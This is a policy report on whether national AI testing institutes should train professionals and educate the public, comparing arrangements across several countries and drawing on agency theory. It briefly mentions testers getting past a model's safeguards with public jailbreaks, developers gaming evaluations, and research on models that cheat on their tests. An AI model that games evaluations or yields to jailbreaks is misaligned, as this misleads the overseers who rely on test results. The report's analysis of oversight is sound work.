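# Training and public education by national AI testing institutes

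## What AI testing institutes do, and who might need teaching

An AI testing institute is a government or government-backed body whose main job is evaluating advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about ten governments now have one or something close to it. Their names and institutional homes vary (Singapore's belongs to a university, Canada's to a ministry), but they all test AI. They examine models built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish guidance on how to test, and tell their governments what they find. A government that has such a body must also decide whether the body should train the people who build, buy, audit or regulate AI, and educate the rest of the public.

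An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, testers typically put it in a sealed-off computer environment, give it the tools a human hacker would have and set it a task, such as breaking into a practice network. They score how far it gets and repeat the run, since the same model may fail once and succeed the next time. Then they compare its score with those of other models.

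Britain's AI Security Institute recently used cyber evaluations to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's own service. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long it takes for a dangerous hacking skill in a company's product to appear in a model that anyone can download and no company can switch off.

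### The first institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the origin of these institutes to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The American institute followed that month and Japan's in February 2024.

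The case for these institutes was that governments knew too little about advanced AI. At the Bletchley summit, governments signed a declaration warning that people might misuse the most capable models, for instance in cyberattacks or biotechnology, or lose control of them, and that nobody understood the models' capabilities well enough to predict them. The companies building the models knew more than governments, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that they could not "mark their own homework". The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. On this reasoning, ministers and officials most needed to learn about AI, and the institute existed to learn on their behalf.

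Araujo and colleagues described the original design of the British, American and Japanese institutes in 2024, when the institutes were between six months and a year old. They found that all three were technical bodies inside government that concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and left other AI questions to other agencies. None had regulatory powers, so an institute of this type could test a model and publish the results but could not order a company to hand the model over or keep it off the market.

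The institutes' work centred on evaluations, and Araujo and colleagues sorted the activity around them into research, standards and cooperation. Research meant mostly practical experiments on how to test models and make them safer. Standards meant guidelines and protocols for industry and government, which were voluntary in Japan and the United States. Cooperation meant that each institute connected its government with companies and researchers at home and with similar bodies abroad.

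Araujo and colleagues did not list teaching as a separate function in this scheme. The closest activity they included was under research, in efforts to "build the field" of AI safety as a whole. That leaves limited room for professional training but does not cover public education.

They also argued that the institutes should keep a narrow mandate because AI affects nearly every sector, and agencies that already know medicine or finance are better placed to deal with its effects there. The most advanced models change so fast that they justify a specialised body that does little besides study them. Anyone who proposes to add teaching to the mandate has to answer that argument, because every course takes time from staff the government hired to keep up with the models.

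Araujo and colleagues report that some critics thought the institutes neglected fairness and bias, or national competitiveness. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or were too close to the companies whose models they tested to be impartial.

The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same international network and runs evaluations. It has always differed from the typical institute, though, because it is also a regulator and can fine the providers of general-purpose models.

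### What has changed since 2024

The names have changed, some of them twice.

| Body | Names | Where it sits, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (since February 2025) | Cabinet Office |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (since October 2026) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce |
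| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024); International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (since December 2025) | No host body; Britain coordinates |

The British institute's focus narrowed when it was renamed. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government said the institute's subject was serious risks "with security implications", and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Observers took the change to mean that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or free speech. Members of the public may well want advice on those subjects, so a British public education programme limited to the institute's own expertise would have gaps.

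The UK's AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from July 2026, moves responsibility for the institute there, and the institute's official page on the government's website also names the Cabinet Office. The institute's own website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up that month. Some accounts instead name the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, probably because the fact sheet announces the move under that office's heading.

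The second American renaming came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) explains that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as AI, so readers can take "SI" in recent American documents to mean AI.

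The American institute's parent agency is less settled than the table suggests. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, and Reuters repeated the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, but NIST was still publishing the institute's work as its own in December. The institute also has no statutory basis yet, though a House committee advanced a bill to provide one in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

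The American institute's role changed along with its name. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes the institute as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Evaluations are still its core work, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the institute must now also assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, follow the state of international competition and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The terms "technical" and "governmental" from the 2024 description still fit the institute, but "focused on safety" fits only if safety means national security.

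The institutes' lack of regulatory power has changed less. The American institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and in 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. A presidential order of June 2026 went slightly further by encouraging developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

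The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has dropped the word "safety" from its name too. Its founding *Mission Statement* included an intention to "encourage a general understanding" of AI safety around the world, the closest any of these bodies came to public education at the start. The network has since focused on the science of measurement, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

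None of this has made teaching a core task. NIST's list for the American institute has six items, none of which is a course, curriculum or public campaign. The British institute's summary of its work also has six items, and the closest to teaching is "informing policymakers".

### Education, publication and promotion

Institutes publish a great deal of information, but calling all of it education would make the word less useful. Education should give a particular group of people knowledge or skills they did not have before, and the teacher can check whether it has.

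Ordinary publication of results does not have this aim. In late 2026, for example, NIST published a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and asked for comments by February 2027. The draft is for specialists who already know why uplift matters. They may learn a lot from it, but NIST does not have to check whether they do. Published results become public education when the institute writes them for people with no professional role in AI, in a form they can act on. For instance, an institute could turn a report on how well models imitate voices into a public warning about phone calls from cloned voices, with advice on how to check who is really calling.

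Promotion aims to get people to use AI more, or to buy one country's AI rather than another's. The US Commerce Department has a separate body for selling American AI abroad, which is clearly promotion rather than teaching. The department presents it in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) as the main national gateway for exports. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* is harder to classify. There the White House offers AI literacy and training for schoolchildren and their teachers, and declares on the same page that America is in a race and intends to win it. AI literacy is the knowledge a person needs to judge claims about AI systems and to use them sensibly, which sometimes means not using them. So one workable test is to class a programme as promotion if it counts pupils as failures when they decide, after the lesson, not to use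 AI for some purpose.

Testing institutes have this problem too. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the American institute's focus areas, the first of which was to support "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release on the network's new name, called public trust in AI "vital to AI adoption". An institute that teaches people in order to raise adoption has a reason to play down the tests that a model failed, though there is nothing wrong with wanting people to trust a technology that has passed its tests.

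### Five audiences

The people an institute might teach fall into five groups, and an argument for teaching one group seldom applies to another. The first four come under professional training, which is for people who build, test, audit, buy or regulate AI systems as part of their job, or who are preparing to. The fifth comes under public education.

An institute's own staff are the clearest example of people who might need teaching. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the methods they use go out of date quickly. Training them is more a staffing matter than a question of the institute's mandate, since any employer may train its own employees.

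Officials and regulators have to make decisions using evaluation results. How much training they need is a question, because someone who buys or regulates an AI system needs to be able to judge an evaluation but may never have to run one.

Universities already teach researchers and students, so the institute has to show what it can add that a university cannot.

Outside evaluators are people or organisations, other than the developer and the government, that test or audit AI systems. They need nearly the same skills as the institute's staff, including the ability to spot a model that cheats on its test, a problem on which NIST has published research. Training them could be mistaken for endorsing them, because clients may take a course certificate from the national institute as proof that the holder is competent.

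The general public is by far the largest group and has the least shared knowledge. A hundred or so specialists cannot teach a whole population themselves, and people will take their warnings seriously only as long as they believe the underlying tests are independent.

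## Deciding whether a testing institute should teach at all

An institute's mandate is the set of tasks that a law, a minister or a founding document gives it. Debates about how wide that mandate should be have mostly concerned subjects other than teaching, such as bias, competitiveness and legal powers. Anyone who wants an institute to run courses or educate the public therefore has to argue from more general claims about what testers know, how scarce testers are and whom people believe.

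### What an institute could offer as a teacher

Testers know some things that almost nobody else knows, partly because they can examine some models before release. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) reports that in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release, and by December it had published tests of a model from each company. The testers got past the Anthropic model's safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", which are requests worded so that a model answers something it should refuse. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) adds that some tests related to national security are open only to government bodies cleared to handle sensitive information.

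Much of this knowledge can't be used in teaching, though. The British institute keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, and companies will not share an unreleased model with testers who might describe it to students. Early access also depends on the companies' goodwill. *Safety first?* (May 2024), from the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, noted reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the early access it had asked for. Open-weight models are also only months behind closed ones in hacking skill, so outsiders can soon study for themselves much of what the institute saw first.

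The institute can teach the craft of testing, such as how to set up a task, how often to repeat it, and how to tell a model that cannot do something from one that lacked the right tools. Some of that is also already public. Araujo and colleagues mention that the British institute has publicly released Inspect, its testing software. But people who have used the software on dozens of models have judgement that it cannot supply, and that judgement is the best reason to have testers teach. It is a reason for them to teach other testers, and perhaps officials who rely on tests, but it matters little for a general introduction to AI, which thousands of people could give.

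Trained people are also scarce. Variengien and Martinet point out that institutes are publicly funded and have to compete with very rich companies for engineers. The British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near those engineers. Poorer countries may have too few experts to test the latest models, and Variengien and Martinet suggest that other governments lend them some by secondment, a temporary posting to another organisation. If an institute trained more people, it and its partners would have more to choose from, but AI companies would recruit from the same group and pay more. That might still make AI safer if the graduates worked on safeguards, but a finance ministry could fairly ask why it should pay to train staff for some of the richest companies in the world.

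Courses might help with hiring more directly, because an institute that spends three weeks teaching 30 young researchers will know which of them it wants to employ. But specialists may have joined the institute because it does only one thing. In *Too Many Things to Do*, a law article on agencies with several goals, Biber (2009) explains that public bodies usually pay less than private employers and compensate with a clear mission that attracts a certain kind of person. Araujo and colleagues think the focus on frontier research may have helped the British and American institutes recruit leading researchers. Someone who took a pay cut to test frontier models may not stay to teach an introductory course every month. So a short, advanced course would probably help recruitment, but a large teaching programme could harm it.

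The remaining argument is that people have more reason to trust a testing institute, which sells nothing, than a company, which has an interest in making its model look good. Brookings compares the institute's work with NIST's tests of facial recognition. Developers have submitted their software voluntarily since 2017, and NIST ranks it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can then compare products without relying on the sellers. Brookings wants the same for general-purpose models. Variengien and Martinet count sharing what an institute learns as one of its three main functions, and they include the public among those it should share with.

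However, an institute could carry out both of these proposals by publishing its results clearly, without teaching a course. Neither proposal includes evidence that people trust a government tester more than other sources. Brookings' own example of a useful public warning came from a private security firm, Enkrypt AI, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material.

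### Reasons to keep to testing

Araujo and colleagues make the fullest argument for specialisation. They stress the pace of AI, and also that the early institutes were small, full of experts and free of complicated procedures. Agencies that distribute money or welfare need such procedures to show that they treat everyone fairly. Araujo and colleagues do not extend this point to courses, but courses would create some of the same burden. An institute with 30 places and 300 applicants has to choose among them, and a company whose engineer is turned down will want to know why a rival's engineer got in. If the institute also grades people, it will need a way to hear appeals.

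An institute also cannot easily free its testers from teaching by hiring separate teachers. The case for teaching rests on what testers learn from testing. Teachers who never test would soon know no more than a good university lecturer, and the institute would have little reason to employ them. So the institute's testers, whom it can least spare, have to teach at least part of the time.

An institute that teaches may also duplicate the work of universities and private firms, which already teach AI. Araujo and colleagues address the same complaint about institutes' work on standards, and argue that some overlap is healthy because a second body may catch what the first one missed. They also say that institutes may "lay the groundwork" for other agencies to develop their own experts. This is the closest they come to supporting professional training, and it applies only to officials.

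Most critics of the narrow focus want changes other than teaching. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in 2024 that developers can game existing tests, for example by training a model on the test questions, and that a small change to a model after testing can undo its safety features. Its deeper objection was that nobody can judge safety from a model alone, since so much depends on the product built around it and the people who use it. It wanted the British institute to test products alongside the regulators of particular sectors, and Parliament to give that institute the power to demand access to models and block dangerous releases. These changes would have widened the British institute's mandate far more than offering courses would. Officials would learn a good deal from testing products with the institute's staff, but the purpose would be to improve the tests.

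In a later study, the same organisation came closer to professional training by calling for certification schemes to support outside evaluators, as UKAuthority reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. Such schemes would create demand for courses, though the body that certifies people need not also teach them.

NAIAC, the American government's advisory committee on AI, also proposed a long list of tasks for the new AI Safety Institute that included neither professional training nor public education. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) named nine areas, including a framework for auditing AI, standards for authenticating AI-generated content and an "observatory" in which outside experts would take turns tracking the technology. The committee's first demand was enough money for the institute to do its own research, because much about evaluation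 was still unknown.

The case against a general teaching role is stronger than the case for one. The arguments in favour are strongest for small amounts of advanced teaching that draws directly on testing. But even a small programme can grow, and economists have a good explanation of why it might.

### When one task is easier to count than another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Their mathematical model shows how the opponents can be right.

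In the model a principal, such as a ministry, employs an agent, such as the director of an institute, who divides time among several tasks. The principal cannot watch the agent work and sees only a measure of the results, with some random error in it. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus at a rate α for each unit of measured performance. For a task that does not compete with any other, the best bonus rate is

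α = B / (1 + r × c × σ²)

Here B is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises as the agent works harder, and σ² is the variance of the random error. When the error is large, the bonus depends heavily on luck, so the principal should rely less on the bonus. If the task cannot be measured, σ² is infinite and the bonus falls to zero.

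Testing and teaching do compete, because a week spent on one cannot be spent on the other. The agent will put each extra week into whichever task pays more, and will do both only if an extra week pays the same in each. So if the principal cannot reward one task, any bonus for the other will draw effort away from the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

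This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, up to that amount, are happy to divide their time as their employer wishes. That seems a reasonable description of researchers who have turned down higher salaries to work for a government.

Suppose an institute's director has 100 staff-weeks to use in a quarter and eight new models to test, four of which have a serious weakness. A thorough test takes ten staff-weeks and finds such a weakness nine times in ten. A quick test takes five and finds it half the time, but its report looks much the same to the ministry. A course takes five staff-weeks and fills all 40 of its places.

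At first the ministry sets no target for courses, and the director makes every test thorough. Then the ministry announces that next year's budget will depend on how many people the institute teaches. The director switches to quick tests and uses the time saved to teach courses.

| | No reward for attendance | Budget depends on attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-weeks on tests | 80 | 40 |
| Staff-weeks on courses | 20 | 60 |
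| Test reports | 8 | 8 |
| People taught | 160 | 480 |
| Serious weaknesses found, on average (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The ministry can see the reports and the attendance, and by those measures the institute has tripled its teaching without any loss to its testing. The ministry cannot see the bottom row, because a report that finds no weakness may mean that the model is safe or that the test was poor. It could not tell the difference itself, which is why it set up the institute. In fact, the institute has made one fewer discovery for every 200 extra course places, and nobody decided that this trade was worthwhile.

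The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding attendance. The ministry could also cap the time spent on courses, at 20 staff-weeks in this example. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such limits can replace bonuses where good work is hard to measure, and they explain some rigid bureaucratic rules this way. Better measurement would also help. The ministry could pay outside evaluators to repeat one test in eight and compare the results.

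A more drastic solution is to give testing and teaching to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when a principal divides many small tasks between two equally able agents, the best arrangement gives each task to only one agent. One agent gets the tasks that are hardest to measure, while the other gets the easiest to measure and receives stronger bonuses. By this logic, the testers should test on a fixed budget, and a separate team or body should teach and be held accountable for its measured results.

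But attendance, though easier to track than learning, is a poor measure of teaching. A separate teaching body with an attendance target would have a strong incentive to run short, easy, popular courses, which is the same problem as with the schoolteachers. Separating teaching from testing would protect the tests, but the ministry would still need a way to check that the courses were good.

### What happened in agencies with several goals

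Biber argues that a theory about bonuses can apply to public agencies, even though governments rarely pay their heads by results, because legislatures and presidents have other ways to reward and punish. They can raise or cut a budget, extend or reduce an agency's responsibilities, or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. These are cruder than a bonus, but they also depend on what politicians can see. Biber therefore expects agencies to neglect any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the agency wants what the legislature wants, because the legislature cannot be sure of that and still has to judge the agency by what it can measure.

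Biber's main evidence is the history of the US Forest Service. Congress founded the Service around 1900 to protect water sources and produce timber. In 1960 Congress added wildlife, recreation and grazing to its goals, and in 1976 set stricter requirements for protecting species, soil and scenery. The Service still went on increasing timber production through the 1980s. Biologists had raised concerns in the 1970s about the spotted owl, which depends on old forests, but the Service was slow to collect information about it. Its employees said in a 1990 survey that it put timber first. The balance between timber and the other goals shifted only in the later 1980s and the 1990s, partly because the Service had begun to hire from a wider range of professions.

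One agency cannot establish a general rule, and Biber admits that other factors complicate this case. The congressional committees that controlled the Service's budget pressed it to cut more timber, and some of its income came from timber sales, so it may simply have done what its funders wanted.

The case is also hard to apply to AI because timber was both easy to measure and one of the Service's original purposes, the one its foresters knew best. The history cannot show which of these mattered more. In a testing institute they would favour different work, since testing is the original purpose but attendance is easier to count. If the ministry's figures matter more, courses will crowd out tests, as in the example above. If the staff's habits matter more, the testers will treat courses as a chore and teach them badly. A government that adds teaching to the mandate should watch for both problems.

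*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) compared a wide range of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. This was partly because an agency with many programmes was more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, which left its staff less sure of its priorities.

On this evidence, the risk of teaching depends on who takes the course. Teaching engineers at a company whose model is under test creates a conflict of interest, like those that troubled nuclear and aviation agencies that both promoted an industry and oversaw it. The conflict is milder where an institute has no power to restrain anyone, but a bad test result can still do a company serious harm. Teaching civil servants avoids this conflict because the institute does not test them.

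Some bodies may still be better off with more than one task. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) examined regulators that also had other work to do, using statistics on how well US federal agencies met their goals, a formal model and a detailed history of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. On average, regulators with other work did worse, but in some cases it was still better to keep the tasks together because they needed close coordination.

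The Minerals Management Service shows how easy it is to misjudge the cause of a failure. It regulated drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the government blamed this combination of roles and split the agency into three. A review of Carrigan's book by his own research centre, the GW Regulatory Studies Center, summarises a different explanation. The staff who collected revenue already worked separately from the safety regulators, and suffered from having too little contact with them. Safety and leasing staff did work closely together, which was riskier, but to the extent that the agency neglected safety, the cause was political and public pressure for more drilling. Carrigan describes a costly cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them after a scandal, and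 may later merge them again.

A good reason to combine two tasks is that doing one helps with the other. Carrigan recounts that defenders of the US central bank said supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy. For a testing institute, the equivalent question is whether teaching improves the tests. Testing supplies material for courses, but the benefit in the other direction is less certain. People on a course might find mistakes in the institute's instructions or report failures they have seen in their own work. If they do so often, teaching and testing help each other, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it becomes safer to reward the one that is easy to measure.

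These studies offer limited guidance at best, because they cover American federal agencies, many far larger than any testing institute, and neither Biber nor Carrigan set out to study bodies that test and teach. Carrigan's comparisons also do not rule out that agencies with many programmes simply have harder jobs. Still, the theory, the case histories and the statistics all suggest that an extra task does most harm when it competes with the main one for staff, produces more impressive figures or serves the people the agency is supposed to scrutinise.

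### Three questions to ask about each proposal

"Should the institute teach?" is too broad a question to answer well. It is better to take one proposal at a time, name the audience and the content, and ask three things about it:

1. Does the task need knowledge that only the institute has?
2. Would anyone else do it?
3. What testing would the institute give up?

If a task needs no special knowledge, the institute should not take it on, even if it is worthwhile. If the task needs the institute's knowledge but a university or another agency is willing to do it, the institute can publish its material or lend a member of staff for a few weeks. The institute should also count organizations that would do the task if paid, since a grant to a university may cost less than a senior tester's time.

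The answer to the third question should list the specific tests that would be dropped or shortened, because "some staff time" is too vague to weigh against the benefits of teaching. If a workshop and a thorough test of a model each take ten staff-weeks, the director should be able to name the model that would go untested or get only a quick test. The minister can then decide whether the workshop is worth it.

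Here is how four proposals might fare. The answers will differ from country to country.

| Proposal | Only the institute has the knowledge? | Would anyone else do it? | Testing given up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory AI course for the public | No | Yes | A great deal, if testers teach it | Leave it to others |
| Briefing for officials on how to read the institute's reports | Yes | Unlikely | A few days' work | Do it |
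| Practical workshop for outside evaluators | In part | A few might, with help | Perhaps one thorough test per workshop | Try it on a small scale, then hand it over |
| Public warning about a weakness the institute has found | Yes, at first | Not until they find it too | Little, as the test is complete | Do it, and ask others to spread it |

The workshop is the hardest of the four to judge, and the right decision will change over time. When a method is new, the institute may be the only place where anyone can learn it. Two years later a university may teach it just as well, and the institute should then stop and put the staff time back into testing. Stopping will be easier if the ministry agreed to an end date at the start.

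## Choosing which body does the training and public education

A government can assign training and public education to the testing institute, the institute's host body (the ministry, agency or university it sits inside), another department or a group of partners. The choice determines who decides what people learn, who teaches them and who is accountable for the result. None of the institutes is much more than three years old, so nobody can yet say which arrangement produces the best teaching. But the way each country divides the work is already clear, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a longer record of combining technical work with education.

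### Leaving education to other departments

In Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, the institute tests AI and other bodies teach people about it. Britain's institute is part of the Cabinet Office. A separate skills programme, TechFirst, helps young people to "get confident with AI", according to the UK government's *TechFirst* page. Because the programme is separate, it can do this without taking up the testers' time.

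The American institute is part of NIST, while a White House task force, set up by presidential order in April 2025, coordinates AI education in schools. NIST has some experience of education through NICE, its cybersecurity skills office. NICE publishes a common description of the tasks, knowledge and skills that cybersecurity jobs require, and colleges and companies build their own courses around it. The American institute could do the same for AI testing. Its staff would need to list what a competent tester can do and update the list occasionally, which is far less work than running courses.

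Canada's institute is part of the industry ministry. It funds university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and uses the National Research Council for projects that the government directs. The Canada School of Public Service trains officials, and other bodies are responsible for public literacy courses. The institute still does some training indirectly, because research grants pay for doctoral students and young researchers who learn by doing the work.

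Australia has the closest pairing of a testing institute with an education body. Its National AI Centre opened in 2021 inside the national science agency, CSIRO, and moved in 2024 to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Centre helps businesses, especially small ones, adopt AI responsibly. In November 2025 the government announced a testing institute in the same department. It planned to send the institute's guidance to businesses and the public through existing channels, including the Centre, which can reach people who are unlikely to read test reports.

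Because the Centre's main purpose is adoption, it may be tempted to play down failed tests. The department could guard against this by letting the institute approve any description of its results and publish its own version if the two bodies disagree.

All four countries protect the testers' time, and their education programmes can reach far more people than an institute could. The weak point is the handover of findings from the institute to the education department. A schools minister answers for the lessons and the institute's director answers for the tests, so neither has clearly failed if a finding is never passed on. The institute needs someone whose job is to pass findings on, and the education department needs someone whose job is to use them.

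### Using a host body that already trains people

Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry. A council of ministries and agencies sets the institute's direction, and IPA runs its daily work. IPA also runs a year-long course for people who protect factories and power plants from cyberattacks, and Japan's national examinations for IT engineers, which attract hundreds of thousands of applicants a year.

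An exam can spread knowledge while taking very little of the testers' time. If the institute's staff spend a few days helping to write questions on AI safety, every school and employer that prepares candidates has to teach that material. IPA showed how easily this can work when it added generative AI to the syllabus of its entry-level exam in 2023, before the institute existed. But exams suit basic knowledge better than how to test models, because examiners need questions with settled answers, and the best way to test a new model may change before candidates sit the exam.

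The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government research institute, hosts South Korea's AI testing institute. The testing institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, near Seoul, rather than at ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon, and South Korea has since given the testing institute a legal basis. ETRI trains graduate students through the University of Science and Technology, which it runs jointly with other government research institutes. Students earn their degrees by working in the institutes' laboratories. This is a good way to train a few dozen people to run evaluations, but it doesn't educate the public.

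So a host body makes teaching cheaper only for the people it already teaches. IPA can reach engineers, and ETRI can reach researchers. Both arrangements have a clear advantage over the separate departments in Britain or Canada because a single head is responsible for both testing and training and can move staff between them. But that head may have other priorities. ETRI, for example, also develops AI, so its testers could have to report a weakness in their own host's work.

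### Using a university

In 2024 Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that already had a training task, as the country's AI safety institute. Nanyang Technological University had opened the Centre in 2022 with money from the government's media and technology regulator and its national research fund. The Centre was set up to develop technologies that let people trust digital systems, such as ways to analyse data without revealing it. The government had also asked it to train about 100 researchers in the field.

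The Centre reverses the usual problem by adding testing to an institution that already teaches. Its staff work at a university, where teaching is a normal part of the job and a doctoral student may be both a trainee and a useful member of a testing team. A university can also award degrees, so it does not need to create a new certificate or appeals system.

But university staff depend on publications for their careers, and a careful test of someone else's model may not produce a paper. Confidentiality is also harder to keep in a laboratory that students and visitors pass through. The target of 100 researchers has the same flaw as an attendance target.

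Nanyang's institute can leave most public education to others, including AI Singapore, a national programme at a different university that runs courses for the public and apprenticeships for engineers. Nanyang answers to its funders under the terms of its grants, so the government can require it to train researchers by writing that into a grant, but has little control over anything the grant leaves out.

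### Sharing the work among partners

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a small central office coordinates work that partner institutions carry out. India chose this design when it announced its institute in January 2025. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, and universities and research institutes do most of the technical work. Another part of the mission, FutureSkills, pays for student fellowships and sets up training laboratories outside the largest cities. The ministry can therefore coordinate this training with the institute's work without asking another department, for example by offering fellowships at the universities that work on AI safety.

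France's institute, INESIA, is closer to a committee. It has no legal existence separate from its members. Two offices steer it: the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the economy ministry's directorate for businesses. Four bodies do the work:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
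- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms

Some of these members already teach. ANSSI has a training centre for officials, gives a quality label to university courses in cybersecurity and offers the public a free online introduction to the subject. Inria supervises doctoral students. France could add AI evaluation to these activities without founding a school.

It is harder to predict whether anyone will do so. A good course on testing AI would need ANSSI's knowledge of attacks, Inria's knowledge of how models work and LNE's knowledge of measurement. Each body has its own director, budget and ministry, and a director who lends three experts to a shared course gets little of the credit. If the course is poor, each can fairly blame the others. To overcome this, a hub needs some money of its own. If it pays for the course, it can require a syllabus, a deadline and a test of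 what people learned, and it can move the money elsewhere the next year.

### Giving one agency supervision, testing and education

Spain put all of these tasks into a single agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). AESIA is mainly a regulator that enforces the European Union's AI law in Spain and can inspect and fine companies. Its testing mostly happens in "sandboxes", where companies try out new systems under supervision, so it does not do the same work as the British or American institute. Spain planned to add that work, and AESIA's first plan of action, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), includes creating an AI safety institute that would cooperate with those abroad.

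AESIA's education duties come from its founding statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), a royal decree published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE. The decree gives the agency four kinds of task: supervision, advice, awareness and training. Article 4 directs these tasks at public and private organisations, to help them apply AI law properly. Article 10 is much broader, making AESIA responsible for creating knowledge, training and outreach about "ethical and humanist" AI, covering both the opportunities and the risks. Article 26 gives one department specific jobs, including practical guides, public campaigns, technical help for judges who ask for it, and courses to prepare people for changes in the labour market.

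That is a wide range of people for one department to teach, and the statute does not require it to teach them all itself. To provide courses, workshops and seminars, the department must propose agreements to AESIA's governing council. So even in the most centralised of the five models, the agency can mainly organise the teaching while partners do it.

The governing council has nine members. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a member of the government, chairs it and has the casting vote. Four other members come from the chair's ministry, one comes from the finance ministry, one comes from the industry ministry, and one is an outside expert. The ninth is AESIA's director, whom the council appoints on the chair's proposal. The 2024 plan listed five more ministries for the council, but when the council met in February 2025, it still had only six ministry representatives besides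 the chair, according to the trade news site Casadomo (2025).

This makes it easy to see who is responsible. A four-year contract with the government sets AESIA's objectives. The council approves a yearly report on how far the agency has met them, and the chair sends it to parliament through the ministry. A control commission also checks progress at least twice a year, but its members come from the council, so most of the checking stays within the government. The statute provides for AESIA's "technical independence", yet the politician who chairs the agency is also responsible for making Spanish AI succeed. A government presentation, La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), described the agency as essential both to gaining the benefits of AI and to minimising its risks.

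The statute also mixes teaching with enforcement by placing AESIA's training department in the same division as the department that prepares penalty cases. An engineer who admits on a course that her company has not checked its system for bias might be talking to a close colleague of the people who could investigate the company. The 2024 plan has a better structure. It puts supervision in one division and outreach in another, the Laboratory of Ideas, Action and Outreach, and gives certification to a centre with some independence.

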